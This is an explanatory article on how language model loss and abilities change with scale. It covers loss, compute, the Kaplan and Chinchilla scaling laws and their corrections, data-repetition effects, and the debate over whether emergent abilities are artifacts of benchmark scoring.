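# Scaling language models by orders of magnitude and the appearance of new abilities

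## Language models, their scale, and what counts as a jump

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A computer can use those probabilities repeatedly to write essays, answer questions and produce working code. Developers have improved language models largely by making them bigger. OpenAI's third GPT model, introduced in 2020, was more than a thousand times the size of its first, introduced in 2018, and the later models in the series did things that the earlier ones could not. GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers when given a few worked examples.

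Researchers disagree about whether abilities like these arrive in jumps, and the answer affects what to expect from a model ten or a hundred times larger than today's. Testing small models gives some warning of what large ones will do if abilities grow steadily with size, but may give none if abilities appear all at once. Part of the disagreement is about words. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that confusion over what "emergent" means has hampered the discussion from the start, and people use "jump" just as loosely.

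### How a language model writes

The unit of text is the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 of a word, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the model. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models use a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

Given the text "The kettle is", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.4 for "boiling", 0.1 for "on" and almost 0 for "Tuesday". The software around the model picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A thousand-word essay takes roughly 1,400 rounds. The loop has no separate planning step, so any plan has to come from the same token-by-token predictions.

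Nobody writes the rules behind those predictions. The network is a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains how training changes them. The training program takes a stretch of real text, has the network predict each token from the ones before it, and measures how poor the predictions were. It then uses backpropagation to work out how to shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the real text more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, the network predicts well and has also picked up much else, including abilities that CSET describes as "discovered, not designed". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the company trained GPT-2 "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text, yet the model could also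 translate and summarise a little.

This stage is pretraining, and its product is the base model. Developers of current systems add a second stage, reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that RL is where a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Raschka (2026) instead says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies the knowledge and the later training lets the model draw on it. The 2020 version of GPT-3 was only a base model, while a recent commercial model reflects both stages, so the effects of scale are easier to isolate in the older evidence.

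### Loss

Researchers score a base model's predictions with a number called the loss. They run the model on text it has not seen, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, and average the results. Here is the calculation for "The kettle is boiling", with invented probabilities and each word counted as one token.

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
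|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| kettle | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| boiling | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The loss is the average, 2.13, and lower is better. "Kettle" contributes more than half the total because the model gave it a low probability. A second model that gave each of the four words twice the probability would have a loss of 1.44. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is about 8.4, as if the model had been choosing among 8.4 equally likely tokens at each step.

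Loss also measures compression. Greene explains that with base-2 logarithms, the right-hand column adds up to the smallest number of bits needed to store the text for a reader who has the same model, which is about 12 bits for the kettle sentence. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), accordingly describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of text.

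A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how that text is split into tokens, so figures from different developers are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this objection to using loss as an industry-wide yardstick in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Loss is also an average over all the tokens in the text. Suppose that one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.99. This improvement lowers the average loss by less than 0.0005. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with abrupt changes in particular abilities, though it does not show that any have occurred.

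### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's scale has three parts: the number of parameters, N; the number of training tokens, D; and the training compute, C, which is the total count of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. The three are tied together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how. To predict one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Backpropagation costs about twice as much again, another 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, and

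C ≈ 6ND.

GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Six times 1.746 × 10¹¹ times 3 × 10¹¹ gives 3.14 × 10²³ operations, the figure that Brown and colleagues report. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about ten years to perform them. The formula omits some of the operations that relate each token to earlier ones, typically less than a tenth of the total. D counts every token processed, including repeats. GPT-3's training went through its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of its filtered web pages.

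An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The early GPT models show how quickly such factors pile up.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Compute to train a model of about this size on 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | about 0.1 billion | less than GPT-2's | 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 GB, about 9 billion tokens | 2.38 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 570 GB of filtered web pages, plus books and other text | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |

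The compute figures in the first two rows are those Brown and colleagues published for two smaller versions of GPT-3, with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, close to the sizes of GPT-1 and GPT-2. The original models were trained on different data, so their compute differs. Shibuya (2022), in *GPT-2*, describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with ten times the parameters and more text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate GPT-2's web training text at about 9 billion tokens.

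The parameter count rose by about one order of magnitude from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and by more than two, a factor of 117, from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The last column rises in proportion to the parameters only because the number of tokens stays fixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extra data uses compute just as extra parameters do. A developer who multiplies both by ten therefore needs a hundred times the compute. "A hundred times bigger" can thus describe two very different models, depending on whether it refers to parameters or compute.

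### Four things people call a jump

A sharp rise is a steep improvement in an ability over a narrow range of scale. The standard example is GPT-3's arithmetic. Brown and colleagues tested eight models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, on 2,000 three-digit addition problems. They put a few solved examples before each problem and counted an answer only if every digit was right. The model with 13 billion parameters got less than 10% correct, while the one with 175 billion got 80.2%. Memorization does not explain the result, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 problems. But OpenAI trained no models between those two sizes, a gap of more than thirteenfold, so the curve between them could have almost any shape. The same eight models also improved gradually on most other tasks, including most of the word-unscrambling puzzles.

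An ability is a surprise if nobody foresaw it, whatever the shape of the curve. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that the GPT-3 team suspected the model's design, in which each prediction draws only on the text to its left, and suggested training a model of similar size that could use text on both sides. Google then trained PaLM, which kept the left-to-right design and used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and PaLM beat chance. More scale was enough, without the design change the GPT-3 team had suggested.

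PaLM's success was both steep and unexpected, but an improvement can be one without the other. An ability can improve gradually for years and still surprise people who never extrapolated the trend. CSET notes that forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated the scores that language models would reach in 2022. A steep rise can also be predictable if some other, underlying measurement changes smoothly. Whether an improvement is surprising therefore depends on the forecasters and their methods as much as on the model.

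Any gradual improvement will also look like a jump if the released models are far enough apart in size. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a handful of examples, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this behaviour as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. To anyone who used GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. OpenAI's researchers, who also had models of intermediate sizes, saw it improve gradually. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy with a few examples rose with model size, faster than accuracy without examples but with no dramatic step.

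Releases also differ in more than size, so comparing them is a poor way to measure the effect of scale. Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of the public recipes and public data sets of 2019 to 2025. They found that six years of better data raised benchmark scores as much as multiplying compute by 12, and six years of better model design raised them as much as multiplying it by 3.7. They used budgets of at most 10¹⁹ operations and suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. Even so, comparing an old release with a new one will overstate the effect of size, because some of the improvement came from better data.

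Finally, progress can speed up in calendar time. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it. This means the typical probability of the right next token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

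That is a large change, but the horizontal axis is a date. A company that spends faster or finds better data will move along a smooth curve of ability against scale in less time, so ability plotted by date will speed up even if the curve against scale has no jump. Raschka, who welcomed the figures, asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis for this or a similar reason. Abilities can also accelerate without better pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same but whose capability scores were 127 and 149; much of the difference came from RL. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, likewise found that progress on three of the four measures it examined sped up around the time such RL-trained "reasoning" models arrived.

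A jump in ability can be a sharp rise, a surprise, a gap between releases, or a speed-up over time, and each requires different evidence. To establish a sharp rise, researchers need many models trained with the same recipe at closely spaced sizes, and they need to check that the steepness does not come from the scoring. To establish a surprise, they need a prediction written down beforehand. To investigate a gap between releases, they need to train models of the missing sizes. A speed-up can be shown only by dated measurements on a test that stays the same. The field's best-known label, "emergent", does not specify which of these the evidence shows. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As CSET observes, this definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues plainly intend both.

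## Loss measured across training runs of different sizes

Testing for sharp rises in ability requires a series of models trained with the same recipe at different scales. Researchers have repeatedly trained such series since 2017 and measured their loss. A team trains dozens or hundreds of models, varying the number of parameters and training tokens, and fits a curve to their losses. Developers use this curve, called a scaling law, to estimate the loss of a large run from smaller ones.

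### The first curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured loss across training runs of different sizes for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For language modelling, they trained models on portions of a billion-word text collection, starting at 0.1% of the whole and roughly doubling up to 40%. For each portion, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest loss. That loss was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.066. This is a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in data multiplies the loss by the same number, here 0.86. On a chart with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

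The measured exponents were far smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that theory at the time mostly predicted, so adding data reduced loss much less than expected. The improvement was also very regular. Two quite different network designs gave almost the same exponent for language, and making a network deeper shifted the line on a log-log plot up or down without changing its slope.

The power law held only above a minimum amount of training data, though. The image classifiers did about as badly as random guessing until they had around 25 pictures of each kind of object to learn from. Hestness and colleagues expected errors to level off again with enough data, when only unavoidable error remained, but none of their real tasks reached that point.

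In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI covered a much wider range using transformers, the network design behind the GPT models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the table that converts tokens into numbers. Their training sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found separate power laws for parameters (exponent 0.076), data (0.095) and compute (0.050), each of which held when the other resources were plentiful or well chosen. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. At a fixed parameter count, the depth and width of the network hardly mattered.

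The trend in loss with compute spanned eight orders of magnitude, with one conspicuous lump where the networks went from one layer to two. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the one-layer networks from the fit and saw no departure from a straight line above the lump.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended spending extra compute mostly on model size. It found that the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times the text. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on about 300 billion tokens each.

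Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not go on forever, because if data grows so slowly, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. That compute estimate is less than three times what was used to train GPT-3. They guessed that the curve would flatten there or earlier.

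### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revisited how to split compute between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split.

In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute budget and trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models couldn't use all that text well and larger ones were trained on too little. The team repeated this for nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and found that the best size grew as compute to the power 0.49. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow roughly in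 proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

This implied that Gopher was about four times too large for its budget. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the claim by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. Its budget was about 190 times the largest one in the valley experiments, so the advice held even when extrapolated a long way. However, Hoffmann and colleagues note that they had only two comparable runs at that scale and none at intermediate scales.

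| Work | Range of scale | Exponents for loss | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word text | data 0.066 | for 10 times the data, 4.9 times the parameters |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 768 to 1.5 billion parameters; 22 million to 23 billion tokens | parameters 0.076, data 0.095, compute 0.050 | for 10 times the compute, 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens |
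| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 million to 16 billion parameters; 5 billion to 500 billion tokens | parameters 0.34, data 0.28 | for 10 times the compute, about 3.2 times each |

The exponents in the last row, which look much larger than the others, describe only the part of the loss that scaling can remove, while those in the other two rows describe the whole loss.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

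Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Training programs usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and had taken the results for shorter runs from partway through it. The learning rate had not yet come down at that point, so the losses were higher than they would have been in a short run whose schedule ended when the run did.

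The explanation accounted for little of the gap, although it is plausible. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) first reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected its set-up piece by piece, using over 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on one of their two data sets. The other gave nearly the same sequence.

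| Set-up | Best model size grows as compute to the power |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.84 |
| plus the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| plus a shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| plus a learning rate that falls over each run | 0.57 |
| with batch size and learning rate tuned for each model size, and no fall in the learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model produces the probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer's operations out of their count, which lowered the total by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Their warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the whole ideal training run of some small models. They also updated the model once every half a million tokens, so small models on small budgets got only a few hundred updates. The final row of the table reaches Chinchilla's exponent with a learning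 rate that never falls, so Hoffmann's explanation can't be the main cause.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Pearce and Song traced the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. This fits well with Porian's account, since the parameters Kaplan and colleagues left out make up a large share of a small model and a tiny share of a large one.

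All of these faults distorted the results at the small end of the range, which changed the slope of the fitted line. The change was hard to notice within the range of the experiments. But extended to Gopher's compute budget, Kaplan's line gives an optimal size of several hundred billion parameters, while Hoffmann's methods gave 40 to 70 billion. The industry trained a generation of oversized models partly because of mistakes in training and measuring some very small ones.

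### The formula, and a thousand times more compute

Hoffmann's third method was to fit a single formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. For example, "The kettle is" can continue in several sensible ways. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent all the patterns in the text. B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having seen too little text to learn those patterns. These last two terms make up the reducible loss and shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

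Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the five constants again. Hoffmann's team had not published the underlying numbers, so they recovered 245 runs from the position and colour of the dots in one of the charts. After setting aside five outliers, they obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a size term of 0.050, a data term of 0.132 and a loss of 2.00. Nearly three quarters of the reducible loss comes from the shortage of data. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.082 and 0.075, and the loss is 1.97. The two terms are nearly equal, which is roughly what compute-optimal training means in this formula.

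The same formula predicts the loss of a larger run. Because C ≈ 6ND, if N and D grow by the same factor, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The table starts from Chinchilla.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | 7.2 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 6.8 |
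| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 | 6.4 |

Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the gains shrink from 0.053 to 0.035 to 0.023. After a thousandfold increase, the typical probability that the model gives to the right next token is about 1.12 times Chinchilla's. Infinite scale would bring the perplexity to 6.2.

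The Chinchilla formula is a sum of smooth curves, so it would fit a smooth line to any data. A jump in loss would have to appear as runs lying well off that line, and few do. In the comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), the formula accounts for more than 99% of the variation in loss in each of four full sets of runs. The outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside had losses up to 70% higher than runs that used similar compute, but these models were trained on very little data for their size, fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The evidence that average loss over all tokens improves smoothly is therefore very good within the range that researchers have sampled densely, but it is much weaker evidence about any one ability.

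### Whether such returns are poor

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues from the same curves that the technology scales badly. He starts from Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.050. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, halving the loss requires 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Kaplan's chart likewise shows the loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold.

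Ord then defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely see powers above three in problems they regard as tractable. In Ord's view, better training methods do not fix this, because they cut the compute needed by some constant factor each year but leave the exponent unchanged. Chinchilla's curve looks worse still, since it bends away from a straight line and so requires even more compute than a power law would.

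The arithmetic is right, and under the refitted formula no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, because 1.82 of it is irreducible. But this is also a reason to doubt total loss as a measure of accuracy. Most of the remaining loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which no predictor could remove, and counting it as error makes any method look hopeless near that floor. Halving only the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 50. That is still a lot of compute, but each halving takes far less than a millionfold increase. A constant floor would also produce a bend like the one in Chinchilla's curve on logarithmic axes. Porian and colleagues saw some curvature too, and found their best losses fairly consistent with a power law that levels off.

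Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with the same compute and largely the same recipe. On WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 7.75 for Gopher to 7.16 for Chinchilla, which lowers the loss by about 0.08, or 4%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.6%, though Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the subjects. Accuracy also rose from 54.4% to 65.1% on 62 tasks from a collection called BIG-bench, and from 71.6% to 82.3% on a reading comprehension test for older school pupils. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the perplexity comparison may overstate Chinchilla's advantage, because it was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test articles. In that case, the true difference in loss would be even smaller.

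One pair of models cannot establish how changes in loss relate to changes in ability in general, but there are other hints in the same direction. A commenter on the online post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* points to 2020 experiments in which other kinds of generative model kept getting better as classifiers even as their loss approached its lower limit. Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated the issue by comparing it to economic growth, which can be smooth without giving any indication of the particular inventions behind it.

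Ord acknowledges that GPT-3, which took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, brought a perceptible leap, as did GPT-4, which took about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. Ord also accepts that the value of a better model might rise much faster than its accuracy, in which case the spending could still be worthwhile. Ord says the scaling laws demonstrate "poor but predictable scaling". That seems a fair description of loss, but no scaling law for loss can establish how much a given drop in loss is worth.

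### How far the fits can be trusted

The worked example uses corrected constants because the published ones were wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's printed formula did not fit the data it was supposed to describe. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13% at typical data sizes. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining improvements so small that the program treated them as zero. One of Hoffmann's lead authors later confirmed this.

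The early stop produced error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. It also made the formula imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods gave about 20 and the Chinchilla model itself used about 20. The refit also gives about 20.

These corrections change the forecast. With a thousandfold increase in compute, the loss in the example would fall from 1.92 to 1.77 using Hoffmann's unrounded constants, and from 1.97 to 1.86 using the refitted ones. The difference between the two starting points is as large as the drop in loss that the refitted formula predicts from ten times the compute. The refitted estimate of the irreducible loss also has a standard error of 0.03, which is more than the gain from the last tenfold step in the table.

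Even a correctly run fit may not determine the curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four real sets of runs, including the one reconstructed from Hoffmann's chart, and fitted the five constants by the usual method, which starts a search from many initial guesses and keeps the best result. They then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set and compared how much compute would be needed to reach a given loss under each curve. The estimates differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

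Part of that spread came from searches that had not found the best fit, but better searching would not remove all of it. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but differed by a factor of 75.

These factors are large because the loss curve is so flat, which is also what troubles Ord. Where ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.02 or 0.03, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss becomes a roughly tenfold error in the compute needed to reach it. A fit can therefore predict the loss of a planned run fairly closely and still be nearly useless for estimating how much compute a target loss requires. Noise matters for the same reason. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed, which fixes a run's random choices, moved the final loss by about 0.02 in their models.

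Researchers also have to choose the form of the equation. Chinchilla's formula adds the loss from having too few parameters to the loss from having too little data, treating the two as independent. Kaplan's formula coupled them, so that a shortage of one changed how much the other helped. *Skaling* combines Kaplan's coupling with Chinchilla's exponents. On a large set of runs called Farseer, its error for models larger than those used in the fit was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. For the runs in that set furthest from the fitted data, the two formulas had nearly the same error. More flexible equations improve the fit near the data more reliably than they improve long extrapolations.

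*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the equation, the training set-up, the evaluation and the fitting procedure can each change a paper's conclusions. Many papers also omit details needed to reproduce their results. Learning-rate schedules show why those details matter. Porian and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate over a run barely changed the best split between model size and data, but substantially lowered the loss, including at larger scales. A curve fitted to runs with one schedule will therefore mispredict the loss of a large run with another.

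The recommendations on model size are more robust than the predicted losses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* re-examined the original analysis under a range of deliberate perturbations and found that its recommendations still held. One likely reason is that loss changes little near the ideal model size. Kaplan estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Developers also deliberately choose sizes other than the ideal. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that this calculation does not include the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users may therefore train a smaller model on far more text.

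### When the text runs short

Chinchilla's formula assumes that the model sees every token once. Developers often do not have that much good text, especially in specialised fields such as mathematics, and so they train for several epochs, or complete passes through the same data. Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the formula to this in 2023 by replacing D with a smaller number, the effective data. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeat passes after the first, the effective data is

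U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))),

where the constant R\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The first few repeats count almost as much as new text. Later ones add less and less, and the total can never exceed U × (1 + R\*). They found that up to about four epochs were nearly as good as fresh data.

Under this formula, repeating text can stop helping a model but can never make it worse. Real models do get worse when they overfit, which means they memorise their training text at the expense of general patterns. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and found that the damage grew faster than the number of repeats. Their formula keeps Chinchilla's three terms, counts repeated tokens in full, and adds a penalty. The simplest version of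 the penalty is a constant times R × N/U, so it is largest for big models with little unique text.

The change reverses some practical advice. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute, the plain Chinchilla formula implies training a model of 700 million parameters for ten epochs. The effective-data formula implies 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and the formula with the penalty implies 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained all three models and measured perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7, respectively. The best model was more than twice the size of any in the runs used to fit the formula. The researchers also found that strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut the penalty by about 70%, so the harm from repeating data depends partly on the training settings.

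Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly, by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh text. Their main set of models had 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeats dropped to half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, which comes to five or six at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Model size itself hardly mattered in this formula. It mattered a great deal when the stock of text was fixed, because a larger model then has less unique text per parameter. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion.

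A fixed stock of text also limits useful compute. In Chai and Xiong's fit, training on half a billion unique tokens gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range they studied, using more compute beyond that point raises the loss, however it is used. Chai and Xiong recommend increasing model size and epochs together until the loss stops improving, whereas Lovelace and colleagues favour larger models and fewer epochs once compute is plentiful. Chai and Xiong used a single training recipe throughout, so the disagreement may be due to details such as weight decay.

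The order of the text also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated one block of text several times before moving to the next, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the same repeats across the whole run. A formula based only on parameters, tokens and epochs cannot capture this difference.

Repeating training data could cancel much of the improvement predicted in the worked example. The last row requires 44 trillion fresh tokens, and that much usable text may not exist. Suppose a developer had 14 trillion tokens and went through them a little over three times. Chai and Xiong's formula for the effect of repetition, at about four bytes per token, adds roughly 0.02 to the loss. The last tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.023, so repetition would cancel nearly all of that gain. This estimate is rough because it applies the formula to a model some 6,000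 times larger than any in their main set.

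## Benchmark scores that rise abruptly with scale, and the dispute over scoring

Because loss is an average, researchers track particular abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. On some benchmarks, language models scored no better than guessing through several increases in scale and then improved steeply. Researchers have debated since 2023 whether these steep rises come from the models or from the scoring rules.

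### The 2022 survey

Wei and colleagues gathered such cases from published results for GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, among others. They define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. In their stricter description, the score stays close to random up to some critical scale and then climbs well above it, a rise that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted. Many of the cases involve few-shot prompting, in which the model reads a few worked examples before the question.

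| Ability | Models that lacked it | First models that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 models below 13 billion parameters | GPT-3 with 13 billion (2 × 10²² FLOP), LaMDA with 68 billion (10²³ FLOP) |
| MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models up to about 10²² FLOP | the largest model in each family (3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP) |
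| Word in Context | GPT-3 and Chinchilla, up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP | PaLM with 540 billion (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the reasoning | LaMDA models below 68 billion | LaMDA with 68 billion (1.3 × 10²³ FLOP) |
| Adding eight-digit numbers better with a scratchpad for intermediate results | LaMDA models below 40 million | LaMDA with 40 million (9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) |

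The thresholds in the right-hand column span a factor of almost 30,000 in compute, so there is no single size at which models become capable. A model can also pass a threshold and still be bad at the task. GPT-3's arithmetic score began to rise at 13 billion parameters, but that model still got only 8% of three-digit additions right, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Thresholds also move as methods improve. Training on tasks phrased as instructions at first helped only models with about 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got a similar effect with 11 billion.

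The largest source of cases was BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks released in 2022. The BIG-bench team measured how steadily performance on each task improved with scale ("linearity") and how much of the improvement was concentrated at one scale ("breakthroughness"). Berti and colleagues report that detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic all had high breakthroughness. They also report that the leaps disappeared when the BIG-bench team used scores that gave partial credit, so the dispute over scoring dates back to BIG-bench itself.

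Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by eye. On 58 of them, scores rose smoothly with scale. They classed another 67 as emergent, including 42 where the ability appeared only with a PaLM model. No model beat chance on 45 tasks, and on the remaining 40, scores were too noisy, fell with scale or fitted no category.

No clear type of task stood out among the 67. The highest shares of tasks with thresholds were in analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding, while arithmetic and mathematics had relatively few. The sorting also involved judgement. Wei and colleagues classed the chemical elements task as rising smoothly, although the BIG-bench team's own measure had marked it as a breakthrough.

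### What a handful of models cannot show

Most of the curves in the 2022 survey have very few points at the largest scales, where the rises occur. The table compares the two largest models in each family.

| Family | Second-largest model | Largest model | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 69 billion parameters | 137 billion | 4.6 times |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 8.7 times |
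| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14 times |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |

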